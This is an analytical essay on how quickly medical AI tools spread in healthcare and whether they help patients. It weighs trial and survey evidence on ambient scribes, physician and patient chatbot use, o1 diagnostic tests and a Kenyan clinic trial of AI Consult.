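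The American record is good evidence for slow diffusion, better than anything in mammography or sepsis, because a product that had worked on live patients at ten sites, with clearance, payment and liability all settled, was still rare more than five years after it went on sale. The delay came largely from staffing, routine and money, as the normal-technology thesis predicts, and a more accurate algorithm would have removed little of it. The evidence is weaker, though, because many clinics may have been right to decide that the exam did not pay at such low volumes, and because they could already have people read the photographs for less.

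## Software that writes the doctor's notes

Many American clinics began paying for ambient scribes when no published randomised trial had tested them, while leaving a cleared and insured eye exam mostly unused. An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Doctors spend about 2.3 hours on notes for every eight hours of patient care, according to *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026). Scribes spread from early pilots to most of the hospitals on Epic's record system in about two years.

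### From recording to signature

The doctor asks the patient's permission and starts a recording, often on a phone. Speech-recognition software transcribes the recording, and a language model rewrites the transcript as a note. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford emergency department where the software drafts sections of the note and the clinician then attests to the finished version, which makes a scribe assistive AI.

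*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) explains that the system transforms what it hears at every step, so the draft is not a direct record of the visit. The system may put a misheard drug name in a fluent, plausible sentence. If the doctor notices a rash but doesn't mention it aloud, the draft will omit it.

Most scribes don't need FDA clearance. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that does administrative work or keeps patient records is generally not a medical device, as long as it doesn't analyse the information to diagnose or treat patients. A scribe that only writes up the conversation is exempt, but one that suggested diagnoses might not be.

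### Two years to most Epic hospitals

The five academic centres in Rotenstein and colleagues' study began introducing scribes in June 2023. In a 2024 survey, 31.5% of American hospitals said they used some kind of generative AI in their record system, and another 24.7% planned to within a year, according to *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* in Becker's Hospital Review. By then some health systems were ready to introduce scribes all at once. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2026) describes one that gave a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians on 15 January 2025.

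Stanford HAI puts adoption of AI scribes at 63% of the hospitals that use Epic. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports the same figure, based on 1,744 of 2,784 Epic hospitals in June 2025. This is closer to a measure of deployment than of adoption, because it includes every hospital whose parent system had installed a scribe or was still installing one, however few of the hospital's doctors used it. Only 42% of American hospitals use Epic, so the count shows that scribes had reached about 27% of all hospitals, plus an unknown number that use other record systems.

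Of the 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe at the five centres by August 2025, only 32% were known to use it in at least half of their visits. Among clinicians whose use the centres could measure, the share was 43%.

Some newer figures are higher. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that 556 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin's health system had a scribe by January 2026 and used it for 64% of the notes where it was applicable. Epic has also made its own AI note-writing tool broadly available (PYMNTS, *Ambient AI Redefines Clinical Productivity at Scale*). Hospitals that keep their records in Epic's software can now get a scribe from the same company, which is how many of them got a sepsis model.

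### Why hospitals report more than trials find

Hospitals report large gains from this software. Stanford HAI lists an 83% reduction in note-writing effort at Sharp HealthCare in California and a 112% return on investment at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, though most of its figures come from press releases and the trade press. Open Minds' *Three Health Systems Report Up To 65% Less Documentation Time* describes pilots at three other systems.

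*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025), the first randomised trial, found much less. It randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla, or no scribe for two months. In the second trial, Afshar and Baumann's team in Wisconsin randomly assigned 66 clinicians to start using Abridge's scribe in one of three waves. The study at five centres is larger but not randomised, and clinicians at four of the centres chose whether to have a scribe.

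| | UCLA | Wisconsin | Five centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 238 | 66 | 8,581 |
| Randomised | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use of the scribe | 30% of visits (Nabla), 34% (DAX) | 71% of notes | At least half of visits for 32% of those with access |
| Time spent on notes | 9.5% less with Nabla, no clear change with DAX | About 20 minutes less per eight-hour day | 16 minutes less per eight hours of appointments |
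| Burnout | Scores about 7% better | Less exhaustion, no clear change in fulfilment | Not measured |

UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that physicians with the AI scribe Nabla cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, from four and a half minutes. Those without a scribe also got faster, by 18 seconds, so Nabla probably accounted for about 23 seconds of the reduction. A hospital that only compared its doctors' times before and after adopting Nabla would have credited it with all 41 seconds.

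The trial also averaged over every visit, including the 70% in which the physician didn't use Nabla. If the whole saving came from the other 30% of visits, Nabla cut the time per note in those visits by about 78 seconds, or nearly 30%. That is close to the 23% reduction MaineHealth measured and the 24% Northwestern found among physicians who used the scribe in more than half of their visits. The estimates therefore differ partly because some count everyone who has the tool and others count only frequent users. For an ordinary visit, 78 seconds is a rough upper estimate, since physicians presumably chose the visits where a scribe would help most.

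The 83% reduction that Sharp HealthCare reported was in effort, but Stanford HAI's chapter summary presents it as a reduction in time. A doctor may put far less effort into a note and still spend several minutes checking it. Artificial settings also make the software look more effective. In simulated primary-care visits, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found 69% less time on documentation, but even there the visits did not get significantly shorter.

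Time saved on notes doesn't necessarily become free time for doctors either. At the five centres, total time in the record system fell by 13 minutes, less than the 16 saved on notes, and after-hours work did not clearly change. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent some of the saved time on other tasks, such as answering patients' messages. In Wisconsin, the fall in after-hours work was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed outliers.

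### Less exhausted doctors

The evidence on burnout is more encouraging, though much of it comes from volunteers. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no control group and analysed only 263 of the 451 people who enrolled. Some hospital surveys are weaker still because so few people replied. Mass General Brigham's *Ambient documentation technologies reduce physician burnout* reports response rates of 22% after 84 days at its own hospitals and 11% after 60 days at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Doctors who had given up on the scribe may have been less likely to reply.

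Clinicians in the trials also reported less burnout with the scribe. In Wisconsin, 56% had high work exhaustion without it and 35% with it. However, clinicians in both trials knew whether they had a scribe and rated their own burnout, so some of the improvement could come from expecting to feel better. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, pooled the burnout results and found that another hospital could plausibly see no improvement.

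If the relief is real, it is surprisingly large for a saving of 16 or 20 minutes a day. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-centre study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that the time saved is unlikely to explain it fully. Clinicians interviewed in Wisconsin said they could concentrate on the patient and had less to keep in their heads, which is another likely reason for the relief.

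### Higher bills

American doctors bill an ordinary visit at one of several levels, depending largely on its complexity, and a fuller note can support a higher level. AI scribes may well produce fuller notes. Adrian Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarises a study that linked scribe use to longer notes and less time spent on documentation.

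Estimates of the extra revenue vary widely. At the five centres, each clinician with a scribe saw about one more patient every two weeks and brought in $167 more a month at Medicare's rates. That is about $79 per extra visit, so the extra visits alone could account for the increase, without any change in billing levels. But *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) cites a Peterson Health Technology Institute report in which one health system gained $1,004 per provider a month. None of the five centres required clinicians to book more patients in exchange for a scribe, and Rotenstein and colleagues regard their estimate for those centres as a lower bound.

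The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents a large group of American insurers, estimated in September 2026 that AI billing tools had cost it about $942 million over two years. LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, reports the association's argument that if patients had really been sicker, they would have received more treatment, but treatment did not rise to match. The companies that make the tools reply that doctors had under-documented their work for years.

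Both sides may be partly right. In Wisconsin, professional coders scored how well 6,110 notes matched the diagnoses on the final bill, giving 6.9 out of 10 to notes written with the scribe and 5.9 to the others. The scores support the companies' claim about better documentation, but they don't show that the visits deserved higher payment. The insurers have an interest in paying less, and their $942 million estimate also covers software that assigns billing codes, so the scribes' share is unknown.

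Unlike CAD, a scribe can pay for itself without a special Medicare fee if it raises what the clinic earns from its visits. The hospital then gains, while insurers and the people who pay premiums pay more, even if care stays the same.

### Errors and patients

Nobody knows precisely how often scribes make mistakes that matter. Physicians at UCLA said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often omissions or wrong pronouns, and reported one mild safety event in roughly 15,000 visits with a scribe. These reports include only what the physicians noticed. Omissions are especially easy to miss, because to notice one the doctor has to remember something that isn't on the screen.

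The Wisconsin team assessed 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.4 for accuracy and 4.0 for how well they combined information, apparently out of 5. A language model seems to have scored the notes, so it may have missed some of the same things the scribe did. Afshar and Baumann also warn that the maker can change the software without notice, so a good result one month may not hold the next.

Doctors are supposed to review the AI's notes and catch errors before they affect anyone, but checking every line uses up part of the time saved. Brady (2026) reports in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that AI scribes' mistakes can be hard to detect and could lead to medical errors and lawsuits. A doctor who signs a note is answerable for whatever errors remain in it, and lawyers and auditors are starting to read these notes closely, according to Shryock (2026) in *Your AI scribe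 is saving you time*.

Patients mostly accept being recorded. Fewer than 10% declined at UCLA, and only 22 people did in the Wisconsin trial. In interviews, Wisconsin patients described their doctors as more attentive, but only 20 of the 856 people invited took part. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes in Pediatric Hematology—Oncology*, a study of children's cancer clinics, found that clinicians felt they communicated better with families, but formal measures of patients' experience did not clearly improve.

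Neither trial was designed to measure whether patients became healthier. The UCLA researchers call for studies of the quality and cost of care, and *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review from October 2026, still lists patient outcomes among the things that need evaluation. The clearest gain for patients so far is the 1.7% rise in visits at the five centres, which should help some people get an appointment sooner. Scribes have therefore spread with very little study of whether they benefit patients.

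### Why doctors wanted it

The most likely reason scribes spread so quickly is that the doctor who decides whether to use one also gets the benefit. A scribe relieves the doctor of a chore, unlike a sepsis alert, which gives the nurse who answers it extra work for the patient's sake. Nearly all of the ten Wisconsin clinicians interviewed after the trial said they would be disappointed, or would think about leaving, if the hospital took the scribe away.

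The software can also be useful before it is very good, because the doctor checks the draft. Fixing a note with two mistakes can still be quicker than writing one from scratch. An autonomous eye exam that was equally error-prone would be unsafe to sell.

Doctors lose no income either, since nobody pays them separately for writing notes. The software threatens the paid work of human scribes, who listen to visits and type the notes. Wisconsin cut the number of clinicians using remote human scribes from 250 to 35 and reduced its costs by $4.4 million. Radiologists can resist software that threatens their fees, but human scribes have little say in what a hospital buys.

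No study has tested this explanation against others, and money clearly matters too. Epic hospitals with stronger finances were more likely to have a scribe. But after adjusting for other differences, only 29% of for-profit hospitals had one, compared with 70% of nonprofits. That gap is surprising if higher billing was the main attraction, but it may reflect decisions by a few companies that each own many for-profit hospitals.

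The spread of AI scribes is awkward for the normal-technology thesis but does not refute it. Health systems bought and installed the software within two or three years, even though medicine is full of safeguards. Regular use came more slowly, and the consultation itself has hardly changed. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call this early use, with the slow reorganisation of work still to come. Wisconsin's human scribes are an exception, because the hospital there reorganised the work quickly.

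## Chatbots used by doctors and patients

Most of the obstacles that kept the autonomous eye exam rare hardly apply to chatbots. A doctor can get a chatbot's opinion on a phone in under a minute. The hospital doesn't have to buy a camera or connect new software to its records, no insurer has to create a billing code, and the best-known medical chatbot is free. Because chatbots run on language models, one product can answer questions about any disease, unlike a program built to spot a single condition on a scan. If ease of use were enough to make patients healthier, chatbots should be among the first tools to do so.

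### What doctors use AI for

The American Medical Association (AMA) has surveyed American doctors about AI three times. In its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of the doctors who answered the question used AI for at least one listed task. The AMA's headline figure of 81% also counts doctors who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered, so 72% is the fairer figure to compare with the 38% reported for 2023. Even that comparison is approximate, because the 2026 survey listed more tasks than before and included partly completed questionnaires.

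Most of this use is reading and writing:

| Task | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
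| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

About one doctor in six used AI to help with diagnosis, up only five percentage points since 2024. The share using it to summarise research tripled. The 72% counted as using AI includes doctors who use only an ambient scribe, because scribes fall under the rows about notes.

Looking something up is hard to separate from getting help with a diagnosis. A doctor who asks a chatbot how to treat a rare infection may tick "summaries" on a survey, even though the answer determines the patient's treatment. *Hospitalists Are Already Using AI* (Maw, Pandita and Burden) discusses a survey of hospitalists, who treat patients staying in hospital. Two-thirds of the 54 respondents used AI, mainly to support clinical decisions such as listing possible diagnoses. A survey this small is weak evidence about doctors in general.

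Verasight's *Physicians Survey* covered about 840 doctors in the summer of 2025. Of these, 54% used no AI in their practice, and 21% used it for clinical decision support, which includes risk prediction as well as diagnosis. The two larger surveys give quite different figures for total use but similar figures, around a fifth, for the share of American doctors who use AI for something like diagnosis.

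A much higher figure, that 76% of doctors use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT in clinical decisions, comes from a 2024 poll by the trade publication Fierce Healthcare and Sermo, a social network for doctors. The American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024) reports a sample of just over 100 doctors. Only doctors who already used general-purpose language models could take part, so the 76% is a share of those users, not of all doctors. If a quarter of all doctors had been using such chatbots at the time, the poll would imply that 19% used them in clinical decisions, which is close to what the larger surveys found.

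### OpenEvidence

Much of the growth in research summaries probably comes from OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. Doctors sign up directly, without going through a hospital's IT department or purchasing process, and drug company advertising pays for the service. By early 2026, 757,000 doctors had signed up, according to MedCity News (2026).

The figures for regular use come from OpenEvidence itself. In January 2026, the company claimed that more than 40% of American physicians used its chatbot on an average day. It also claimed about 18 million consultations with verified physicians in December 2025, up from about 3 million per month a year earlier. The investment researcher Sacra quotes a later company claim that more than 50% use it daily and more than 65% monthly.

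These claims are consistent only if most doctors use the product lightly. Eighteen million consultations a month is about 580,000 a day. If the United States has roughly a million practising doctors, 40% of them is 400,000, so each daily user would be asking between one and two questions a day. The AMA survey fits the claims less well. Within weeks of the company's announcement, 39% of the doctors surveyed said they used any AI product to summarise research, at any frequency. A single product can't easily have had more daily users than that, unless many doctors use it for something they wouldn't describe as summarising research. The AMA also has an interest in the product. Its *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* repeats the 40% as the company's estimate and mentions that the AMA's JAMA Network journals supply OpenEvidence with content.

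Even if the company has overstated its reach by half, a product that didn't exist before 2021 has spread through a cautious profession in a few years. Doctors mostly took it up on their own. Maw and colleagues say doctors are adopting AI faster than health systems can guide or govern its use, often without any training. In the AMA survey, 71% of doctors were concerned about patients' privacy when they used AI tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools their institution provided. 88% said validation by a trusted body was important before they adopted a tool, although very few of the chatbots they already use have been tested in a trial with patients.

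Hospitals installed Epic's first sepsis model without checking it, though they could have tested it against their own records. When doctors privately choose their own chatbots, a hospital may not know which patients' care the chatbots affected.

### What the models can do alone

The case for using chatbots in diagnosis rests on tests that the models take without a doctor. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) ran the best of these tests in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, comparing two OpenAI models from late 2024 with hundreds of doctors. They gave one of the models, o1-preview, 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78% of cases, and its first choice was correct in 52%.

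In printed cases, a doctor has already picked out the facts that matter. So Brodeur and colleagues also tested AI on the records of 76 real patients at a Boston emergency department, this time using the full o1 model. At three points in each patient's visit, o1 and two senior doctors read the record so far and listed possible diagnoses. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and could almost never tell which were the model's. The table gives the share of patients for whom each list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

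| | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| After seeing the emergency doctor | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 82% | 79% | 70% |

On arrival, when staff know least about a patient, o1 diagnosed 51 of the 76 patients correctly, while the two doctors diagnosed 42 and 38. By admission, the gap between o1 and the better doctor was two patients.

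This result is stronger than most from the 2010s. The records were unedited and the model was compared with experienced doctors, so part of the validity gap that affected CheXNet has closed. An earlier version of the paper, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues' *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), called the model's abilities superhuman, but the title and abstract of the published version don't use the word.

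The more modest title is justified for several reasons. The model and the doctors worked only from text that other staff had written, but a doctor at the bedside can also see how ill the patient looks. Emergency doctors often have to decide who needs treatment first and who can go home, rather than name the disease. On a set of teaching cases, o1-preview was not clearly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses that are too dangerous to miss. The two graders gave the same score only 54% of the time.

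Outside experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* were mostly impressed but had reservations. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon at the University of Edinburgh, said that producing a good list of diagnoses is not the same as improving care. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that nobody had analysed which patients the model got wrong. If its errors fall mainly on elderly people or those with unusual symptoms, a good average is less reassuring.

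A model's advice can also be expensive. Xi (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, summarises a comparison across 200 cases in which the tests and referrals recommended by language models cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians. When a model is scored on whether its list includes the right diagnosis, the other entries do little to lower its score. In a clinic, each of those entries may lead to a scan or a referral, and some of these will reveal harmless abnormalities that need further tests.

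### Doctors with a chatbot beside them

In 2024 Ethan Goh of Stanford and colleagues published a randomised trial of doctors using AI. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, they gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The results surprised many people who had expected doctors and AI to do best together.

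The same research community ran a similar trial on treatment decisions with 92 doctors. Brodeur and colleagues later gave the cases from both trials to o1-preview, so the median scores can be compared.

| | Diagnosis | Treatment decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with usual sources | 74% | 34% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
| o1-preview alone | 97% | 89% |

In the diagnosis trial, GPT-4 scored far above the doctors, but using it barely improved their scores. In the trial on treatment decisions, using it raised doctors' scores to the same level as the model's. Xing suggests that they may have been deferring to it. Equal averages can't prove that, since doctors could reach the same score with different answers. But doctors using GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone in either trial, although one would hope they would if doctors and the model made different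 mistakes.

The table probably exaggerates how much better the models are. It covers only six diagnosis cases and five treatment cases, and o1-preview's lead over the doctors on diagnosis was not statistically significant. The graders also gave points for written reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis. A model writes all of this out every time, but the doctors in Goh's trial spent less than ten minutes on a case on average and may have left out points they knew.

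GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the trial is mostly out of date as a measure of what AI can do. It still shows that giving doctors a better source of advice doesn't guarantee better decisions. Maw and colleagues blame the way the doctors were given the tool, since people without training may ask the wrong questions or misjudge the answers. As evidence, they cite a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians received training and followed a set procedure, considering the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy improved markedly.

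*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, found that the format of a model's advice also made a large difference. Physicians who received advice did better overall than those who received none. A standard answer raised accuracy by 5 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

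*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reviews trials of this kind and notes that their results still conflict. Better average accuracy can also hide a new kind of mistake. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report both effects in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. This resembles the experiment in which radiologists did better with confident AI predictions and worse with uncertain ones.

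If training and a better procedure can recover much of the lost value, this part of adaptation might take months rather than decades. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit from electric motors, but a hospital can run a training course in an afternoon. But most of the evidence so far comes from written cases, where doctors have time to follow the procedure and no patient is waiting.

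### Sixteen clinics in Kenya

The most informative trial in ordinary care took place at 16 primary-care clinics run by the company Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Most of the care there is provided by clinical officers, who have three years of training and often no senior colleague to ask. One might therefore expect them to gain more from good advice than specialists in Boston would.

The clinics' AI, called AI Consult, uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to automatically read what the clinical officer enters in the patient's record. It shows a green light if it finds nothing wrong, a yellow one for advice and a red one for something that may be incorrect or harmful. The officer can ignore its feedback. This design avoids some of the problems in Goh's trial, because the officer doesn't have to think of a question or remember to use the tool.

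In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. They followed the patients for 14 days and asked experts to judge whether treatment had failed.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 |
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
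| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients who died or went to hospital | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

Treatment failed slightly more often with the AI. But once Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, though plausible values ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment can reverse the result because the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. One busy clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients seen with AI and 9% of those seen without it. If patients at such clinics are more likely to return unwell for reasons unrelated to the AI, the raw figures make the AI look worse than it is. The adjusted result is the better guide, but it is not statistically significant, so the trial didn't show that AI Consult made patients healthier.

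Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to rate the recorded diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note as good when the officer had used AI Consult. The University of Birmingham reported this finding under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The finding deserves some caution because the experts were judging records, and AI Consult responds to what is in the record. An officer can turn a red light green by writing a fuller note, without necessarily treating the patient differently. The trial found little difference between the two groups in correct use of antibiotics, unnecessary use of malaria drugs or diagnosis of high blood pressure.

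The red alerts help explain why. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of them and rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinical officers followed it fully in 20%, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the officer's response was unjustified in 72% of cases, so the responses left much more room for improvement than the advice did. A more accurate model could have improved at most the remaining 8% of this advice, although it might also have raised alerts that GPT-4o missed.

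Two features of the trial made a benefit hard to detect. Only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure, since most people who visit a primary-care clinic get better whatever happens there. Penda was also already auditing its officers' work and giving them feedback, so there were fewer mistakes left to prevent. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that it would take more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital stays. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the general difficulty. Researchers can be fairly sure the model caused a change in something close to its advice, such as the quality of a note, but outcomes that matter more, such as deaths, depend on many things besides the advice.

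### How the 2025 Penda study fits in

A year before the trial came out, another study of AI Consult had made news with a much more positive result. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) covered 39,849 visits at Penda clinics. According to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*, OpenAI and Penda published the study, which found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool.

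The two studies are separate but closely related. Agweyu and colleagues describe the earlier one as a quality-improvement study that used an almost identical tool in the same network of clinics. Several of the earlier study's researchers worked for Penda, and its lead author, Robert Korom, also co-authored the trial paper. The trial is the more independent of the two because researchers at other institutions led it.

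The two studies also measured different things, so both can be right. The 2025 study counted errors in care, and the trial counted patients who didn't recover. If AI Consult prevents 16% of diagnostic errors, but most of those errors concern coughs and rashes that clear up anyway, few patients will be better off two weeks later. Citing the 2025 study as proof that chatbots help patients assumes that fewer errors lead to better health, which the trial couldn't confirm.

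### Patients with a chatbot

Patients can use chatbots without asking a doctor, and many apparently do. In the AMA survey, 30% of doctors thought most of their patients were using AI, though only 8% said most of their patients told them so. These figures are doctors' guesses, and they don't show what the patients asked.

Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on whether this helps, with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read a description of a medical problem and had to decide what might be causing it and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could use one of three language models from 2024, including GPT-4o. A control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

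When Bean and colleagues gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models did no better than the control group, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

Information was lost in both directions. People often left out details the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations, so about half the loss came afterwards, when people failed to pick the right condition out of the model's answer. A model that knows more medicine would not fix either problem by itself.

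Doctors know better than patients which details matter, but they can leave things out too. Peter Bonis is the chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer, which sells a rival reference service for doctors. The American Hospital Association reports that he asked Microsoft's chatbot how to treat a urinary infection and deliberately didn't mention that the imaginary patient was pregnant. A good doctor would have asked whether she was, but the chatbot recommended antibiotics that could have harmed the fetus.

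Google's experimental medical model, AMIE, takes a medical history by questioning the patient, which should reduce the first kind of loss. Google researchers had already tested it as an aid to heart doctors in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026). In October 2026 *The Lancet* published the first study of AMIE with real primary-care patients. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, 98 patients at a Boston clinic talked to AMIE up to five days before an appointment. It gave them a list of possible diagnoses, and their doctors received the transcript. In more than half of cases, its suggestions matched the diagnosis that doctors eventually confirmed.

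Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on safety grounds, although they corrected or added to as many as six. That is encouraging but not very precise. Even if 3% of conversations were dangerous enough to stop, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 98. The study, which Google's parent company paid for, had no comparison group, so it can't show that AMIE improved anything, despite the hopeful title of Google's announcement, Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026).

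The clearest measured benefit to patients comes from therapy chatbots. Heinz and colleagues tested one with adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, reports that symptoms fell more among those who used it than among those on a waiting list. People on a waiting list know they aren't being treated yet, so some of the difference may come from chatbot users receiving attention and hoping to improve. The trial doesn't show that the chatbot is as good as a human therapist, but many people who need a therapist are on a waiting list.

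In this trial the conversation was itself the treatment, which may matter. A patient who learns from a chatbot that a headache could be serious still has to believe it, get an appointment and persuade a doctor. Someone using a therapy chatbot can benefit without any of those steps.

### The gap that remains

Slow adoption can't explain why so little benefit has appeared. Doctors adopted chatbots for looking things up within about three years of ChatGPT's release, and the Kenyan clinical officers had AI Consult open at every visit. Fewer doctors use chatbots for diagnosis (17% in America), but the trials gave people the tools directly and still found less improvement than the models' scores would suggest.

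Part of what remains is a validity gap. The 94.9% in Bean and colleagues' study measured how well a model reads a complete description, and patients don't provide one. A test in which the model had to question a confused or frightened person would have predicted the disappointing result. AMIE suggests that developers can work on this problem directly, and better models may solve it.

The Kenyan trial is the best evidence of a gap between using AI and benefiting from it. GPT-4o was already working from the clinics' own records, and nearly all of the advice that the panel reviewed was sound. But clinical officers didn't change what they did, and patients' health didn't change enough to measure. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that use comes well before benefit, in a case where regulation, payment and purchasing caused none of the delay. It doesn't yet support their claim that the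 remaining stages take decades, because the trial enrolled patients for only three months and nobody reorganised the clinics' work or required officers to respond to red alerts.

The trial also doesn't rule out a benefit. Its best estimate is five fewer treatment failures for every 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues call any such effect modest, but only about 20 patients in 1,000 had a treatment failure without the AI, so five fewer would be a reduction of a quarter. The model cost four cents per patient. A larger trial could show whether the benefit is real.

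## What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

Doctors took up chatbots within about three years of ChatGPT's release, and most hospitals on Epic's record system had an ambient scribe about two years after the early pilots. But the autonomous eye exam was still rare after five years on sale, despite FDA clearance and, for part of that time, a Medicare fee. All these tools entered the same sector, with the same courts, insurers and professional habits, so the reason some spread much faster than others must be something that differs between the tools.

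| | Mammography | Other radiology | Sepsis alerts | Eye exam | Ambient scribes | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity gap | Wide for CAD, mostly closed for newer AI | Wide in the 2010s, uncertain now | Wide for Epic's first model, narrower for its second | About ten points, measured before sale | Narrow for drafting, though error rates are uncertain | Narrowing for written cases, wide for patients' own questions |
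| Adoption lag | CAD: seven years from under 5% to 74% of use; newer AI: too early to say | About four years from little use to half of radiologists | About three years to hundreds of hospitals | Still rare after five years | About two years to most Epic hospitals | About three years for looking things up |
| Benefit gap | CAD: no benefit found; newer AI: more cancers found, deaths unmeasured | No clear benefit to patients | Fewer deaths reported, but not in randomised trials of the main products | More people screened, eyesight unmeasured | Less exhausted doctors, patients' health unmeasured | Mostly unproven |
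| Who decides | Clinic or screening programme | Hospital or practice | Hospital | Clinic | Hospital buys, doctor chooses when to use it | Doctor or patient |
| Who pays | CAD: Medicare; newer AI: clinic or programme | Mostly hospital or practice | Hospital | Clinic up front, insurer per exam | Hospital, then insurers if bills rise | Advertisers or the user |
| Who is liable | Radiologist | Radiologist | Clinician | Maker, if the clinic follows the label | Doctor who signs | Doctor, if one uses it |
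| Are errors caught before they count? | Partly | Partly | False alarms yes, missed cases no | No | Often, but omissions slip through | Sometimes by doctors, rarely by patients |
| Is a paid service displaced? | CAD: no; newer AI: Europe's second reading | Not while a doctor must read every scan | No | Hardly, if it reaches people who would go unscreened | Human scribes' work, not doctors' | Hardly so far |
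| New equipment or work | Checking marks | Checking marks | Answering alerts | Camera, operator, time in the visit | Checking drafts | Almost none |

Better evidence did not bring faster adoption. The eye exam had one of the smallest validity gaps when it went on sale but spread the slowest, while hundreds of hospitals installed a sepsis model that turned out to miss two thirds of cases. Liability doesn't explain the difference in speed either. Clinics are still reluctant to use the eye exam even though its maker accepts liability, while doctors sign AI-drafted notes despite bearing the risk themselves.

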